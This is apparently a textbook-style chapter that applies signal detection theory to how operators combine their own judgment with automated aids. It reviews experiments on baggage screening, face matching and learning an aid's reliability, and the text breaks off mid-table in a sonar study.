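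Because reliability depends on the criterion, comparing percentages correct can make the worse judge look better. A screener with a d′ of 2 who adopted a β of 49 would judge 98.2% of the bags correctly, compared with 93% for the aid at its neutral setting. But the screener would find only 17% of the items, and would score barely higher than someone who passed every bag, who would be right 98% of the time.

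### The cost of each error

Making the fewest errors is the right goal only if all errors are equally bad. At an airport, missing a weapon is far worse than searching a harmless bag. The best criterion then becomes

β = (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss).

If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, β at the checkpoint is 1, so the neutral setting is best even though it produces hundreds of false marks.

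Searching a bag is justified when the probability that it contains an item exceeds a threshold, which depends on the value of finding an item relative to the burden of a search. The controller deciding whether to turn an aircraft faced a similar threshold. A marked bag has a 21% probability of containing an item, so searching it is justified if finding an item is worth the burden of at least five searches. For an unmarked bag, the probability is 0.15%, and finding an item would have to be worth about 650 searches. A screener can therefore have good reason to search a marked bag while believing that the mark is probably false.

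### Confidence in a particular case

A mark's predictive value is still an average over all marked bags, some with evidence just above the criterion and others with far more. For an aid with a d′ of 3 and a neutral criterion, in a test where half the bags contain an item, the probability of an item is 57% if the evidence exceeds the criterion by 0.1 standard deviations and 95% if it does so by 1 standard deviation. At a base rate of 2%, these probabilities fall to 3% and 29%. A mark alone doesn't show the operator the difference between such bags, but a probability for each bag shows how confident to be in each case, provided that the probabilities are well calibrated for that base rate.

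Accuracy can also vary with the kind of case. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares committees of people with an AI model on questions about AI safety. The model was slightly more accurate overall, with 65.3% of the questions right against the committees' 62.5%. But on deceptive alignment, where an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims, the committees got relatively many questions right that the model got wrong. On bias and fairness, the model got many questions right that the committees got wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have got 78 to 79% right. That is an upper bound, since nobody knows this in advance, but the subject of a question is known beforehand and could guide the choice.

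Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Under their strict definition, people must tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts all the advice from a highly accurate system may perform well, but is "merely complying" with it.

An operator may be unable to meet this definition. If nothing on the display or in the operator's experience distinguishes the aid's wrong answers from its right ones, the best available policy may be to accept them all, including the wrong ones. The standard then includes hindsight, as Pew's ideal awareness does. It makes more sense for comparing operators who have some way to spot the aid's errors.

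### Following, shifting and weighting

An operator who is less accurate than the aid may still have useful information. Bartlett and McCarley describe several ways to combine two judgments, and three of them show how much combining can help. Suppose half the bags contain an item, the screener's d′ is 2 and the aid's is 3, and their errors are independent.

The simplest strategy is to follow whichever of the two is more accurate. Here, the screener accepts all the aid's answers, and the pair has a d′ of 3. The argument from average accuracy supports this strategy, but it makes no use of what the screener sees.

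The screener can instead look at each bag but shift his or her criterion after seeing the aid's answer. That answer works like a new base rate, so the best β is again (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is now the probability of an item given the aid's answer. After a mark, *p* is 0.93 and β is 0.075, so the screener should agree with the mark unless his or her evidence favours "no item" by more than 13 to 1. A screener who did this would overrule three or four of every hundred marks, and nearly three quarters of those decisions to overrule would be correct.

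At the checkpoint, the screener should shift the opposite way after the same mark. With *p* at 0.21, β is 3.7, so to make the fewest errors, a screener should answer "yes" only if their own evidence favours an item by more than 3.7 to 1. After no mark, β is about 650, and almost no evidence would be strong enough to justify a "yes". If misses are worse than false alarms, all these values fall in proportion.

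The best strategy is to weight both pieces of evidence, which is possible only if the aid reports how strong its evidence is. Scale each judge's evidence so that it has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0 for harmless bags and d₁ or d₂ for bags with an item. A weighted sum with weights *a*₁ and *a*₂ then separates the two kinds of bag by

(*a*₁d₁ + *a*₂d₂) / √(*a*₁² + *a*₂²)

standard deviations. This is largest when the weights are proportional to d₁ and d₂, and it then equals

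d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²).

For values of 2 and 3, the result is √13, or 3.61. The table compares the strategies.

| Strategy | d′ | Errors in 1,000 bags |
|---|---|---|
| Screener alone | 2.00 | 159 |
| Follow the better judge (the aid) | 3.00 | 67 |
| Shift the criterion after the aid's answer | 3.27 | 51 |
| Weight both equally | 3.54 | 39 |
| Weight both in proportion to d′ | 3.61 | 36 |

When the less accurate judge's estimate is used well, it removes almost half of the errors that remain when the screener simply follows the aid. The exact weights matter little, as with the simple rules for combining cues. Equal weighting beats following the more accurate judge whenever the less accurate judge's d′ is more than 41% of the other's. These results are upper limits on the pair's performance, and people usually fall short of them.

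### Errors that the operator and the aid share

The table assumes that the screener and the aid make their errors independently, but both of them look at the same X-ray image. If a laptop hides a knife from one, it may well hide it from the other. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, gives the best possible d′ for a team whose members' errors are correlated. For two judges with a correlation of ρ, his formula reduces to

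d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²).

The last column of the table below shows the result if the screener keeps the weights of 2 and 3, which would be best if the errors were independent.

| Correlation of errors | Best possible d′ | d′ if the screener ignores the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| 0.25 | 3.27 | 3.25 |
| 0.50 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| 0.67 | 3.00 | 2.84 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the screener can add very little, and a screener who overlooks the correlation does slightly worse than the aid alone. The weaker judge, here the screener, adds nothing when the correlation equals the ratio of the two sensitivities, which is 2/3 in this case. Above that point, the best weight for the screener's evidence is negative, because that evidence mainly helps to identify the noise in the aid's evidence. Benefiting from this would require knowing the correlation very precisely.

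An operator who reads the same sensor as the aid can easily have nothing to add to its estimate. Suppose a signal raises the sensor's reading by 3 units and the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 1. An aid that uses the reading perfectly has a d′ of 3. The operator sees the same reading but adds his or her own errors, which raise the total standard deviation to 1.5 and lower d′ to 2. The correlation between their errors is then 1/1.5, or 0.67. Because the operator's judgment contains the same information as the aid's with more noise, no weighting of the two can improve on the aid alone. If the aid also loses some of the information in the reading, the operator may still have something to contribute.

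Agreement between a person and an automated system is also weaker evidence when both rely on the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. With a single positive opinion, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both opinions are positive and their errors are independent, the probability is 83.1%. But if the system only repeats what the doctor saw in the same image, the probability is still 6.5%.

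Amin and colleagues use the term "correlation neglect" for treating overlapping evidence as independent. They measure overlap as the share of the aid's cues that the person already has. Suppose an operator estimates a quantity from nine equally informative cues, and an aid uses four cues, three of which the operator already has. The aid's one new cue could reduce the mean squared error by a tenth. But an operator who treats the aid's estimate as entirely new counts three cues twice, and the error ends up about 1% higher than without the aid. If the aid used eight cues, six of them already known to the operator, the overlap would still be 75%, but the same mistake would leave the error about 10% lower than without the aid. Whether the mistake makes the aid harmful can therefore depend on the aid's strength as well as the overlap. Amin and colleagues find that when the overlap is very high,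 it is best to let either the person or the aid decide alone.

In practice, the errors of people and models tend to be correlated, though by very different amounts. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of the language models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between the errors of people and a model was 0.22 on social science experiments and 0.96 on questions about future events. The human forecasts of future events were so poor, with a mean squared error of 0.51, that the higher correlation may not apply to competent forecasters. Instructing the models to reason differently from people made the correlation negative in only one of twelve combinations of instruction and task. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and a model, compared with 0.60 between two different models, so a person was a more useful second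 opinion in that study than another AI system.

### What the operator would need to know

Following the better judge requires the least knowledge, but the operator still has to know which judge is better. Bartlett and McCarley say that to use the full weighting, people would need to know how their own evidence varies in each state, how the aid's evidence varies, and how their sensitivity compares with the aid's. They would then have to calculate a weighted average for every case. Amin and colleagues add that people would also need to know the dependence between the two judgments, including when each is more likely to be right. The table lists the information a screener could normally expect to have.

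| Information | Use | Normally available? |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Predictive value, criterion | Roughly, from records, but items that nobody found are missing from them |
| Aid's hit and false-alarm rates | Predictive value, comparing judges | From tests, often with different bags and a different base rate |
| Costs of misses and false alarms | Criterion | Only if the organisation has decided on them |
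| Strength of the aid's evidence | Weighting | Only if the display shows it |
| Screener's own sensitivity | Comparing judges, weighting | Only if somebody tests the screener with known bags |
| Strength of the screener's own evidence | Shifting, weighting | As a feeling of confidence, which may be badly calibrated |
| Correlation of errors | Weighting | Hardly ever |

Byun and Wilder explain why the last kind of information is so scarce. An operator can easily compare the aid's answers with his or her own, but somebody has to find out the true state to learn which answers were errors. Agreement alone doesn't show this, because two judges may agree often either because both are skilled or because they make the same mistakes.

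They also ask what an operator can safely do without knowing how good the aid is. If its exact relation to the truth is known, any new information in its answers is useful. If the operator knows only that the aid has at least some minimum accuracy, a small weight on its answers is still certain to help, provided that its errors are independent of the operator's or tend to go the opposite way. With positively correlated errors, the gain is certain only if

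γ < δ × (share of the variance in the operator's judgments that is noise).

Here δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the aid's answers and the truth, and γ is the highest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors. If 20% of the variance in the operator's judgments is noise, γ must be less than a fifth of δ. A good operator who shares the aid's sources can therefore rarely be sure that an aid of unknown quality will help.

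Screeners seldom know the correlation as a number, but they often know where their information comes from. If a screener has only the X-ray image that the aid has already analysed, and tests under similar conditions show that the aid is much more sensitive than the screener, the screener has little reason to overrule it. A screener who has opened the bag, or who recognises a marked shape as a common medical device that the aid often mistakes for a weapon, has evidence that the aid lacks.

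## How people combine their judgment with an aid's

In the X-ray example, a screener who accepted all the aid's answers would make 67 errors in 1,000 bags, and one who combined those answers with their own judgment as well as possible would make 36. In experiments, people with a good aid are usually more accurate than they would be alone, but less accurate than the aid would be without them.

### Blue or orange

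Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments in 2017 in which people recruited at an Australian university judged whether images made of blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was hard because each dot had only a 52% chance of being the main colour. Participants had an aid with a d′ of 3, like the one in the X-ray example. In the cover story, they were geologists sorting a mineral by eye while the aid tested its chemistry. The aid's errors were independent of the participants' errors.

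After practising, each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, and learned after each one whether the answer was right. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time and that they could disagree with it. In the first experiment, the aid gave a colour and a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, it gave only the colour. The third was the same as the first, except that participants gained 5 points for each right answer and lost 5 for each wrong one. In the table, a hit is an orange image called orange, and a false alarm is a blue image called orange.

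| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 37 | 36 |
| Hit rate, alone → with aid | 0.82 → 0.90 | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.82 → 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate, alone → with aid | 0.14 → 0.10 | 0.13 → 0.08 | 0.14 → 0.10 |
| Gain in d′ | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

In the first experiment, the aid raised the participants' accuracy from 84% to 90% and their d′ to about 2.6. Following the aid every time would have given them 93% and a d′ of 3. The best possible combination of their own judgment and the aid's would have put their d′ about 1.06 higher than it was.

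The strength ratings brought no measurable gain, although they contained a lot of information. If the two colours are equally common, a rating of 2.14 means that the aid is 99.8% likely to be right, while a rating of 0.20 means 65%. Participants could have followed the aid when the rating was high and relied on what they saw when it was low. They knew only that higher numbers meant stronger evidence, but they could have learned more from the feedback they received on many images. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) reports that presenting the ratings in other formats did not help either.

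### Seven strategies

Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with seven strategies. Four of them appeared in the X-ray example: weighting the two judgments in proportion to d′, weighting them equally, shifting one's criterion after the aid's answer, and following the better judge.

The other three are cruder. One is to answer "orange" whenever either the person or the aid does. Another is to flip a coin whenever the two disagree. The third is probability matching, which means choosing an answer about as often as it is right, like the person who called heads on 70% of the bent coin's flips. With a 93%-reliable aid, a person who does this sides with the aid in 93% of disagreements.

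If a person sides with the aid in a share *q* of disagreements, chosen at random, the pair's hit rate is

H = *q*·H(aid) + (1 − *q*)·H(person),

and the false-alarm rate follows in the same way. For coin flipping, *q* is 0.5. A person with a hit rate of 84% and an aid with one of 93% then have a joint hit rate of 89%.

The first two columns of figures below are for a person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3. The last column shows how far each strategy's predicted d′ was above or below the participants' actual d′ in all three experiments combined.

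| Strategy | d′ | Errors in 1,000 cases | Prediction minus result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight both in proportion to d′ | 3.61 | 36 | +1.00 |
| Weight both equally | 3.54 | 39 | +0.92 |
| Shift the criterion by the best amount | 3.27 | 51 | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either does | 3.09 | 113 | +0.46 |
| Follow the better judge | 3.00 | 67 | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | 2.90 | 73 | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | 2.42 | 113 | −0.27 |

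Answering "orange" whenever either the person or the aid does gives a respectable d′ but leads to many errors, because the pair answers "orange" far too often. The participants' results fell between those of probability matching and coin flipping, and only the gap of 0.11 is small enough to be due to chance. The archived manuscript omits the squares from the formula for the best weighting and misprints the false-alarm formula for shifting the criterion. *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later study, gives the correct false-alarm formula.

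### Why neither probability matching nor coin flipping fits

Two different strategies can produce the same d′, so Bartlett and McCarley also measured how strongly the aid's answers influenced the participants' answers. They calculated the criterion, *c*, separately for images that the aid classified as orange and images that it classified as blue. A negative *c* means that a person is biased toward answering "orange". The table shows the criterion that each of three strategies implies when the aid's answer is "orange", again for a person with a d′ of 2. When the aid's answer is "blue", the criteria are the same with the sign reversed.

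| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability matching | 99% | 94% | −1.9 |
| Best shift of the criterion | 99% | 62% | −1.3 |
| Coin flip | 92% | 58% | −0.8 |

The participants' criterion after "orange" was only about −0.6. They were much more willing to contradict the aid than probability matchers would be, so the similar d′ was a coincidence. The aid also shifted their criterion slightly less than coin flipping implies, yet they were more accurate than coin flippers would have been. Each participant saw only about seven wrong answers from the aid in 100 images, so the individual estimates are rough, but not rough enough to explain the gap from probability matching.

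Probability matching is still a convenient way to predict roughly how accurate people will be with an aid, and Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers use it for this.

### The sluggish criterion

Bartlett and McCarley think the participants most likely shifted their criterion towards the aid's answer, but not far enough. They estimate that the participants shifted by 0.54 after one answer and 0.60 after the other, when the best shift was 1.19. People in other detection tasks also adjust their criterion too little when the base rate or the consequences of errors change, and researchers call such a criterion "sluggish".

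In the X-ray example, a screener who shifts only half as far as they should will overrule a mark when the evidence against it is nearly 4 to 1, although the best threshold is 13 to 1. The screener then overrules about nine marks in every hundred instead of three or four. Only about half of these overrulings are correct, so the screener's work adds nothing to the aid's accuracy.

But the participants did worse than the aid, so the results can't be fully explained by a typical person shifting halfway. Differences between people may explain some of the rest. In the example, a screener who doesn't shift at all makes 159 errors in 1,000 bags, one who shifts halfway makes 70 and one who shifts fully makes 51. People who hardly shift therefore lower average accuracy more than people who shift fully raise it.

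Another account fitted the data equally well. It assumes that each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however strong their own evidence is. The account fitted only if these shares were spread evenly across participants, from never deferring to always deferring. Bartlett and McCarley thought people were unlikely to vary so much. That is a weak reason for preferring the sluggish criterion, since people may in fact differ that widely.

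Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tested the two accounts in two experiments. Participants decided from numerical readings whether a signal was present, and the task was harder for some groups than for others. The best fit was a mixture of the accounts, in which people choose at random on each trial whether to shift their criterion or defer to the aid. A sluggish criterion is therefore only one way people lose accuracy.

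### Better aids, less efficient use

*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) reports a later experiment that compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. Only the two more accurate aids improved people's performance. Yet people made close to the best possible use of the 60% aid and used the other two much less efficiently.

This makes sense because ignoring a nearly useless aid is close to the best way to use it. The table shows how much someone with a d′ of 2 loses by ignoring an aid that gives only yes-or-no answers.

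| Aid's reliability | Errors in 1,000 cases if ignored | Errors with the best use | Unnecessary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 159 | 154 | 5 |
| 85% | 159 | 93 | 66 |
| 96% | 159 | 34 | 125 |

An operator who relies a little on every aid will seem to use a bad aid skilfully and to make too little use of a good one, even though they treat both the same way.

In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) varied the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task among 127 participants. Participants always performed below the best possible level, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People ought to rely on the aid more in both situations, but participants did not increase their reliance enough. An organisation that buys a better aid can therefore expect only part of the improvement that the aid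 makes possible.

### Searching bags

Tasks closer to an operator's work than the coloured dots have produced similar or worse results. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images of bags, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Three experiments varied the timing of the aid's answer, how certain participants were of the target and how often it appeared. Performance was similar in all three and closest to coin flipping.

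Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students. Half of each group worked with an aid that was right 75% of the time and could be switched off. It responded to every bag with a weapon, but it sometimes marked harmless bags or the wrong object. The aid raised the students' d′ from 1.15 to 1.49, while the screeners' d′ hardly changed, from 2.29 to 2.33.

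The screeners nevertheless agreed with the aid more often than the students did. When the aid gave an alarm, the screeners called the bag dangerous 76% of the time, compared with 58% for the students. The screeners passed 96% of the bags it did not mark, compared with 88% for the students. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experts are better at judging an aid's reliability and use the aid to confirm their own decisions.

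However, agreement with the aid is poor evidence of reliance on it. Every bag without an alarm was harmless, so anybody good at the task would pass most of them. Based on the unaided groups' average d′ and criterion, screeners would have passed about 94% of harmless bags without the aid, and students about 89%. The figures with the aid were almost the same, at 96% and 88%.

### Matching faces

Border officers compare travellers' faces with passport photographs, often with an automated system that makes the same comparison. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) had 160 people in the United States decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each participant judged 40 pairs alone and 40 after seeing the answer of a simulated system, which was wrong about two of those 40 pairs. Everyone knew that the system was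 right 95% of the time.

The participants were right 82% of the time alone and 91% with the system. Of the 160 participants, 86 did worse than the system, 37 equalled it and 37 did better, including 15 with perfect scores. Only 8 of those who equalled it had accepted all its answers. Another 8 had corrected both its errors but overruled two correct answers. With only 40 pairs, luck affects the scores, but the people who equalled or beat the system had also been more accurate alone than the others.

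The published averages also make it possible to work out how the system's answers changed people's errors.

| Share of participants' answers that were wrong | Without the system's answer | With the system's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 38 pairs that the system judged correctly | 18% | 7% |
| 2 pairs that the system judged wrongly | 22% | 44% |

The average participant rejected 2.6 correct answers and accepted 0.9 wrong ones. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* calls the first kind of error disuse and the second misuse.

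If misuse instead means relying on an aid more than it merits, the participants on the whole did not misuse the system. They relied on it too little, even though it often misled them. Someone who is right 82% of the time alone, and whose errors are independent of the system's errors, would score highest by accepting about three quarters of the system's wrong answers and rejecting fewer than 1% of its correct ones. The participants accepted 44% of the wrong answers. Even the best policy would give such a person a score of only 95.7%, so a person of ordinary ability can add little to a system this accurate.

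An earlier group of 101 people took a harder test with a better system, which was right 97.6% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 76% to 85%, still more than 12 percentage points below the system's. The gap in the later experiment was about 4 points. This fits the finding that people use aids least efficiently when the aid is good and the task is hard. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed five earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock (2022) and found that people's performance was closest to what the least efficient strategies predict.

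### Does an aid make decisions faster?

Accuracy is not the only possible benefit, since an aid might also save time. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, had students decide quickly whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. One aid was right 82% of the time and another only 50%, which is no better than guessing. They measured efficiency by comparing response times:

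C(*t*) = ln F(*t*, alone) / ln F(*t*, with aid),

where F is the share of responses made by time *t*. If 60% of responses come within 600 milliseconds without the aid and 70% with it, C is 1.4. A value above 1 means that the aid speeds up decisions, and a value below 1 that it slows them down.

When the aids were right, C did not differ reliably from 1, so correct suggestions saved no time overall. Wrong suggestions slowed the students down on easy shapes in the first experiment, where they used one aid per session, and on all shapes in the second, where the aids alternated at random. The better aid improved accuracy in the second experiment, but only on difficult shapes.

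Aids help most with difficult tasks, even though people use them least efficiently there. Zhang and colleagues found the first by comparing people with their own unaided performance, while Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues found the second by comparing them with the best possible performance. A hard task leaves more room for an aid to help, and people use only some of it.

### Why people overrule a better judge

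One possible reason is that people lose trust when they see an aid make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues review research suggesting that people expect automation to be perfect, so they underestimate its reliability after seeing it err. The face-matching participants saw three examples beforehand, including one error, and on average estimated the system's accuracy at 88%, although they had been told it was 95%. Those who said they trusted the system improved more, by a median of 10 percentage points compared with 6 for those who did not.

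But distrust cannot explain most of the shortfall. Of the 160 participants, 130 said they trusted the system, and their average was still below 95%. It is also unclear whether one kind of error is especially damaging. Parasuraman and Riley blamed much disuse on false alarms, but in a baggage-screening experiment described in Bartlett's thesis, false alarms from a 95%-reliable aid harmed people's performance no more than misses did.

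Overconfidence is another possible explanation, since Sieck and Arkes found that it contributes to the neglect of decision aids. But the face-matching participants underestimated their accuracy on the unaided pairs, thinking on average that they had been right 64% of the time when the true figure was 82%. They rated the system 24 points above themselves, yet overruled it. Only 25 believed they were better than the system, and they achieved less of the improvement open to them. Even so, someone who is modest about their overall score can feel certain about a particular face and may overrule the system on that one.

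Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people ignored the strength ratings to save the effort of reading and remembering a number for each image. That is plausible for the ratings, but it doesn't explain why people overruled the aid, since copying its answer would have been easiest. People also aren't simply incapable of combining two judgments. In McCarley (2020), *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, pairs of people working together were much more efficient than people working with an aid.

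People may also want to take part in the decision. In the face-matching experiment, 127 of the 160 participants predicted that they would score below 95% with the system's help, and the average prediction was 81.5%. Carragher and colleagues think participants may have known they would overrule correct answers. Or participants may have thought of combining two judgments as averaging them, since 81.5% lies between the 64% they estimated for themselves and the 88% they estimated for the system. The experiments may also encourage participation. Bartlett and McCarley's instructions told people to use their own best judgment, and volunteers who copy every answer may feel that they have not done the task. Nobody measured this wish to take part directly in these experiments, so it remains a guess.

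The evidence best supports a less specific explanation, that people rely on aids moderately and adjust too little for the aid's quality and the task's difficulty. This accounts for the results with both good and bad aids, but leaves open why people adjust so little.

### When people rely too much

Other research has found that people can also follow an aid when it is wrong. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that computer marks on mammograms help people search for cancers when the marks are right and hinder them when the marks are wrong. In the face-matching experiment, trusting the system helped participants accept its correct answers but made them worse at catching its errors. Participants who trusted it accepted 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 33% for those who did not.

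Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with shapes. In their first experiment, when the suggestions were wrong, students were less accurate with the 82% aid than with the 50% aid. The researchers attribute this to complacency, which means failing to check an aid because it is usually right. Their results may understate the problem because they excluded four students who were wrong more than half the time when the 82% aid gave wrong suggestions about difficult shapes. The researchers took these errors as a sign that the students weren't engaging with the task, but students who relied heavily on the aid would also make them.

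People can also rely too much on poor aids. Zhang and colleagues cite a review which found that automation less than about 70 to 75% reliable may leave people worse off than no automation. They also cite research in which people kept relying on flawed automation to save their attention for other work, and evidence that reliance rises under time pressure.

How much people rely on an aid may depend on what happens if they do nothing. In the dot, baggage and face experiments, participants had no other work, saw the evidence for every case and had to give an answer each time. These conditions make it easy to overrule an aid. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had other duties, and the ship continued on its course unless somebody noticed that the navigation system had failed. An operator in that situation has to make an effort to check the aid but not to rely on it. The degree of automation may matter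 for the same reason. *Transparent systems, opaque results* lists it among four influences on how much people depend on an aid, along with reliability, difficulty and transparency. The paper notes that most research on the other three has used aids that only diagnose a situation.

High reliability can lead an operator both to reject an aid's correct answers and to accept its wrong ones. Suppose that an aid is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, and that an operator rejects 3% of its correct answers and accepts 80% of its wrong ones. The operator then makes about 30 errors by overruling the aid and 8 by following it. Relying on the aid more would reduce the total. But if the 30 errors are unnecessary bag searches and the 8 are missed weapons, the organisation may prefer an operator who overrules the aid even more often when it classifies a bag as safe.

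## Finding out how reliable an aid is

In most experiments on combining judgments, researchers told participants how often the aid was right. Operators at work often have to find this out for themselves. They can watch how the aid's answers turn out, check them against the raw data, get a figure from someone who has tested the aid, or learn enough about how it works to predict its errors.

| Way of learning | What can defeat it |
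|---|---|
| Watching outcomes | Few cases, rare events, missing or late feedback, changed conditions |
| Checking the raw data | The operator's own errors, especially those that the aid shares |
| Being told | Tests under other conditions, or a figure that is out of date or easy to misread |
| Understanding how the aid works | A method too complicated to follow, or situations that never came up in training |

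### Counting the aid's errors

Suppose an operator has seen an aid be right in 18 of 20 cases. The obvious estimate of its reliability is 90%, but luck matters a lot in so few cases. If the aid's true reliability is *p* and its errors are independent, the probability of exactly *k* right answers in *n* cases is

P(*k*) = *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) × *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If an aid is right in 18 of 20 cases, the 95% interval for its reliability runs from about 68% to 99%. An aid with a reliability of 68.3% would get 18 or more right only 2.5% of the time, and one with a reliability of 98.8% would get 18 or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. A screener who is right 84% of the time when working alone therefore can't tell from these 20 cases whether the aid is more accurate. With 180 right answers in 200 cases, the interval would shrink to between 85% and 94%, which would be almost enough to conclude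 that the aid is more accurate.

The count takes much longer when events are rare. At the checkpoint where 2% of bags contain a prohibited item, a screener has to check about 1,000 bags to see 20 that test the aid's hit rate. Even after *n* cases without an error, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, so an aid that has made no errors in 300 cases could still have an error rate of about 1%.

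Operators often learn the outcome in only some cases, or never. If screeners open only the bags that the aid marks, they will open 872 of the 10,000 bags in the earlier example and find an item in 186. They will see the 686 false marks but none of the 14 misses. From what they see, the aid will appear to be right 21% of the time and to miss nothing, although it is actually right 93% of the time and misses 7% of the items. Late feedback is also a problem, because the aid or the conditions may have changed by the time it arrives.

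In a noisy environment, an aid's reliability is also hard to judge from a few outcomes, because even a good estimate can turn out wrong by chance. Suppose 20 pairs of aircraft each have a 62% probability of conflict, and one tool answers "conflict" for all of them while another answers "no conflict". The second tool is worse, but it has a 19% chance of being right at least as often as the first. If a tool gives probabilities, somebody has to check their calibration over many cases, as with the controller's confidence.

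### Using one's own judgment as the answer key

Without outcomes, an operator can still look at the raw data and see whether the aid seems right. This works well for obvious errors. For hard cases, it mainly measures agreement. If the screener is right 84% of the time, the aid is right 93% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on

0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.07 = 79%

of the bags. A screener who counts every disagreement as the aid's mistake will therefore put its reliability at 79% and think it worse than his or her own judgment. Even a perfect aid would score only 84% by this method. An aid that made exactly the screener's own mistakes would score 100%.

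### How people's estimates follow experience

Even with complete feedback, people have to estimate an aid's reliability from a series of right and wrong answers, and that reliability may change along the way. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compared several formal models of this process, using the judgments of 240 students from three earlier experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. The students classified vessels on a sea chart into six types, saw an aid's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the correct answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be right. Nobody warned them when the aid's reliability changed.

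The simplest learning model that did well is the delta rule. After each case, the person moves the estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate).

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. In a variant called the two-kernel delta rule, a person keeps both a slow and a fast estimate. The person normally reports the slow one but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, since a large difference suggests that the aid's reliability has changed.

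The table gives a worked example with learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35 and a threshold of 31 percentage points, the average values for one of the eight groups of students.

| Latest answer from the aid | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong | 87% | 59% | 87% |
| Wrong | 85% | 38% | 38% |
| Right | 85% | 60% | 85% |

Of the other models, one assumed that reliability never changes and gave every past case equal weight. Three assumed that people recall a past case or pattern of cases and judge by that. Another, named after the saying "if it ain't broke, don't fix it", assumed that people keep an estimate until the evidence against it builds up, and then jump to a new one. A baseline model included no learning.

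Strickland and colleagues scored the models on how well they fitted each student's judgments, with a penalty for extra parameters. The two-kernel rule had the best total score in seven of the eight groups, and in the eighth it lost only because of one student with unusual answers. But the students differed a good deal. Among those for whom one model was clearly best, the two-kernel rule was that model for 17% to 48%, depending on the group.

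The estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability but lagged behind and did not fully reach it. The average slow learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.04. When an aid's reliability changes, a slow estimate with a rate of 0.01 covers a third of the distance to the new level in 40 cases, and one with a rate of 0.04 covers four fifths. The latest answer also strongly affected what students reported, so they could overreact to a single error and still be too slow to notice a lasting change.

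No learning rate keeps an estimate stable while an aid's reliability is constant and also adjusts it quickly when reliability changes. If an aid is steadily right 90% of the time, an estimate with a learning rate of 0.35 varies around that figure with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, compared with 4 points for a rate of 0.03. Giving every case equal weight is best if reliability stays constant, but it can be dangerous if reliability changes. For example, an aid might be right in 950 of 1,000 cases and then, after a sensor fault or a cyberattack, in only 12 of the next 40. Its overall record would still be 92%, whereas someone with a learning rate of 0.03 would have lowered their estimate from 95% to about 49%, much closer to the new reliability of 30%.

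The students had no other task and learned the right answer within moments of each decision. Strickland and colleagues expect that busy operators may stop tracking an aid's performance and rely on their earlier opinion of it. The answer slider also reset to 50% each time, which may have pulled the estimates towards the middle.

### Telling operators which errors to expect

A single reliability figure doesn't show how many of an aid's errors are false alarms and how many are misses. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when people learn which kind of error to expect. Seventy adults, mostly students, looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed, half of which contained a mine. An automated target-recognition system drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine, and it was right 83% of the time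 at both of its settings.

| In 100 images | Few false alarms | Many false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mines marked | 39 | 45 |
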